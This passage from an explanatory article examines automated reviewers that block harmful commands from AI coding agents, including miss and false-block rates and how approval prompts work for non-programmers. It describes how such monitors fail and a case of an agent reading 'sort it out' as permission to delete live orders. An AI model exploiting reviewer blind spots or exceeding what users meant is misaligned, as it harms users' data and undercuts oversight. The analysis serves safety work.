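Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the reports, the same reviewer model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so the reports mainly kept it from blocking harmless commands. A decision took about three seconds with or without the reports.

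This approach suits operators who can't read commands, but Caper can undo changes only inside its container. A platform would have to give Caper a copy of the hosted database, much as Replit does when it tests changes before publishing, and hold back any emails. The study tested each task once, with no real users and no attacker who knew how the system worked.

### What changes for people who cannot program

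In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change affects people who ask a desktop agent to sort their files as well as people who write software, but the test results in the announcement apply only to Claude Code.

Automated review is probably still an improvement on approval prompts for people who cannot program. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully reviews every action. People who can't read the commands can't review them that way, so they lose little by letting a model do it. But the model may miss more for them than the published miss rates suggest, because its review depends on what the user writes.

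A programmer might write "delete the test orders from the development database", which gives the reviewer an action, a target and a limit. Someone who can't program is more likely to write "the orders page is a mess, can you sort it out?" The reviewer may block a deletion they wanted, or treat "sort it out" as permission to delete real orders.

Ji and colleagues found that vaguer wording had no clear effect on the miss rate. It was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, but lowest, at 72.7%, for one of the levels in between. Even the vaguest requests included a ticket number, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", so the study can't show what happens when users don't know the name of the thing they want changed.

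The agent would often solve this by asking a good question, such as "Do you want to keep last year's orders?", which people can answer without knowing anything about databases. But auto mode encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. That suits a developer who wants to leave a long task running, but it removes some of the few questions that an operator who can't program can answer well.

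The questions that remain can be much harder to answer. Suppose the reviewer blocks a change to a live database, and the agent asks the operator for permission. The operator replies "yes, do whatever you need to". That reply doesn't mention the action or the danger, so it shouldn't lift the block. The data is safe, but the app is unfinished and the operator doesn't know what to write. If they ask the agent for the right words and paste them in, they are again approving something they don't understand.

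Prompts that appear after repeated blocks deserve more suspicion than ordinary ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. At Anthropic's earlier error rates, the reviewer would miss 17% of the harmful actions and block 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it would block about 42 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. About half of the blocked actions would be harmful, compared with one in 200 of all proposed actions. Clicking "yes" out of habit would therefore be most dangerous at these prompts.

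An operator could use this without reading the command, by refusing and getting help when a prompt follows a block. They would fairly often be wrong to refuse, because repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, according to Anthropic. The remedy is to give the reviewer a list of trusted code repositories, storage and web domains. Anthropic expects an administrator to do this, but a bakery owner with a booking page doesn't have one.

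Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. On a platform such as Lovable, where drafts and the published app share one database, this advice could apply to almost any database change. An operator who can't read the change can follow the advice only by finding someone who can. Otherwise, they need a limit that keeps the agent away from the live data. Willison, who can read the commands, reached a similar conclusion from Anthropic's results. He wants to find productive ways to run agents without giving them access to data or tools that could cause harm.
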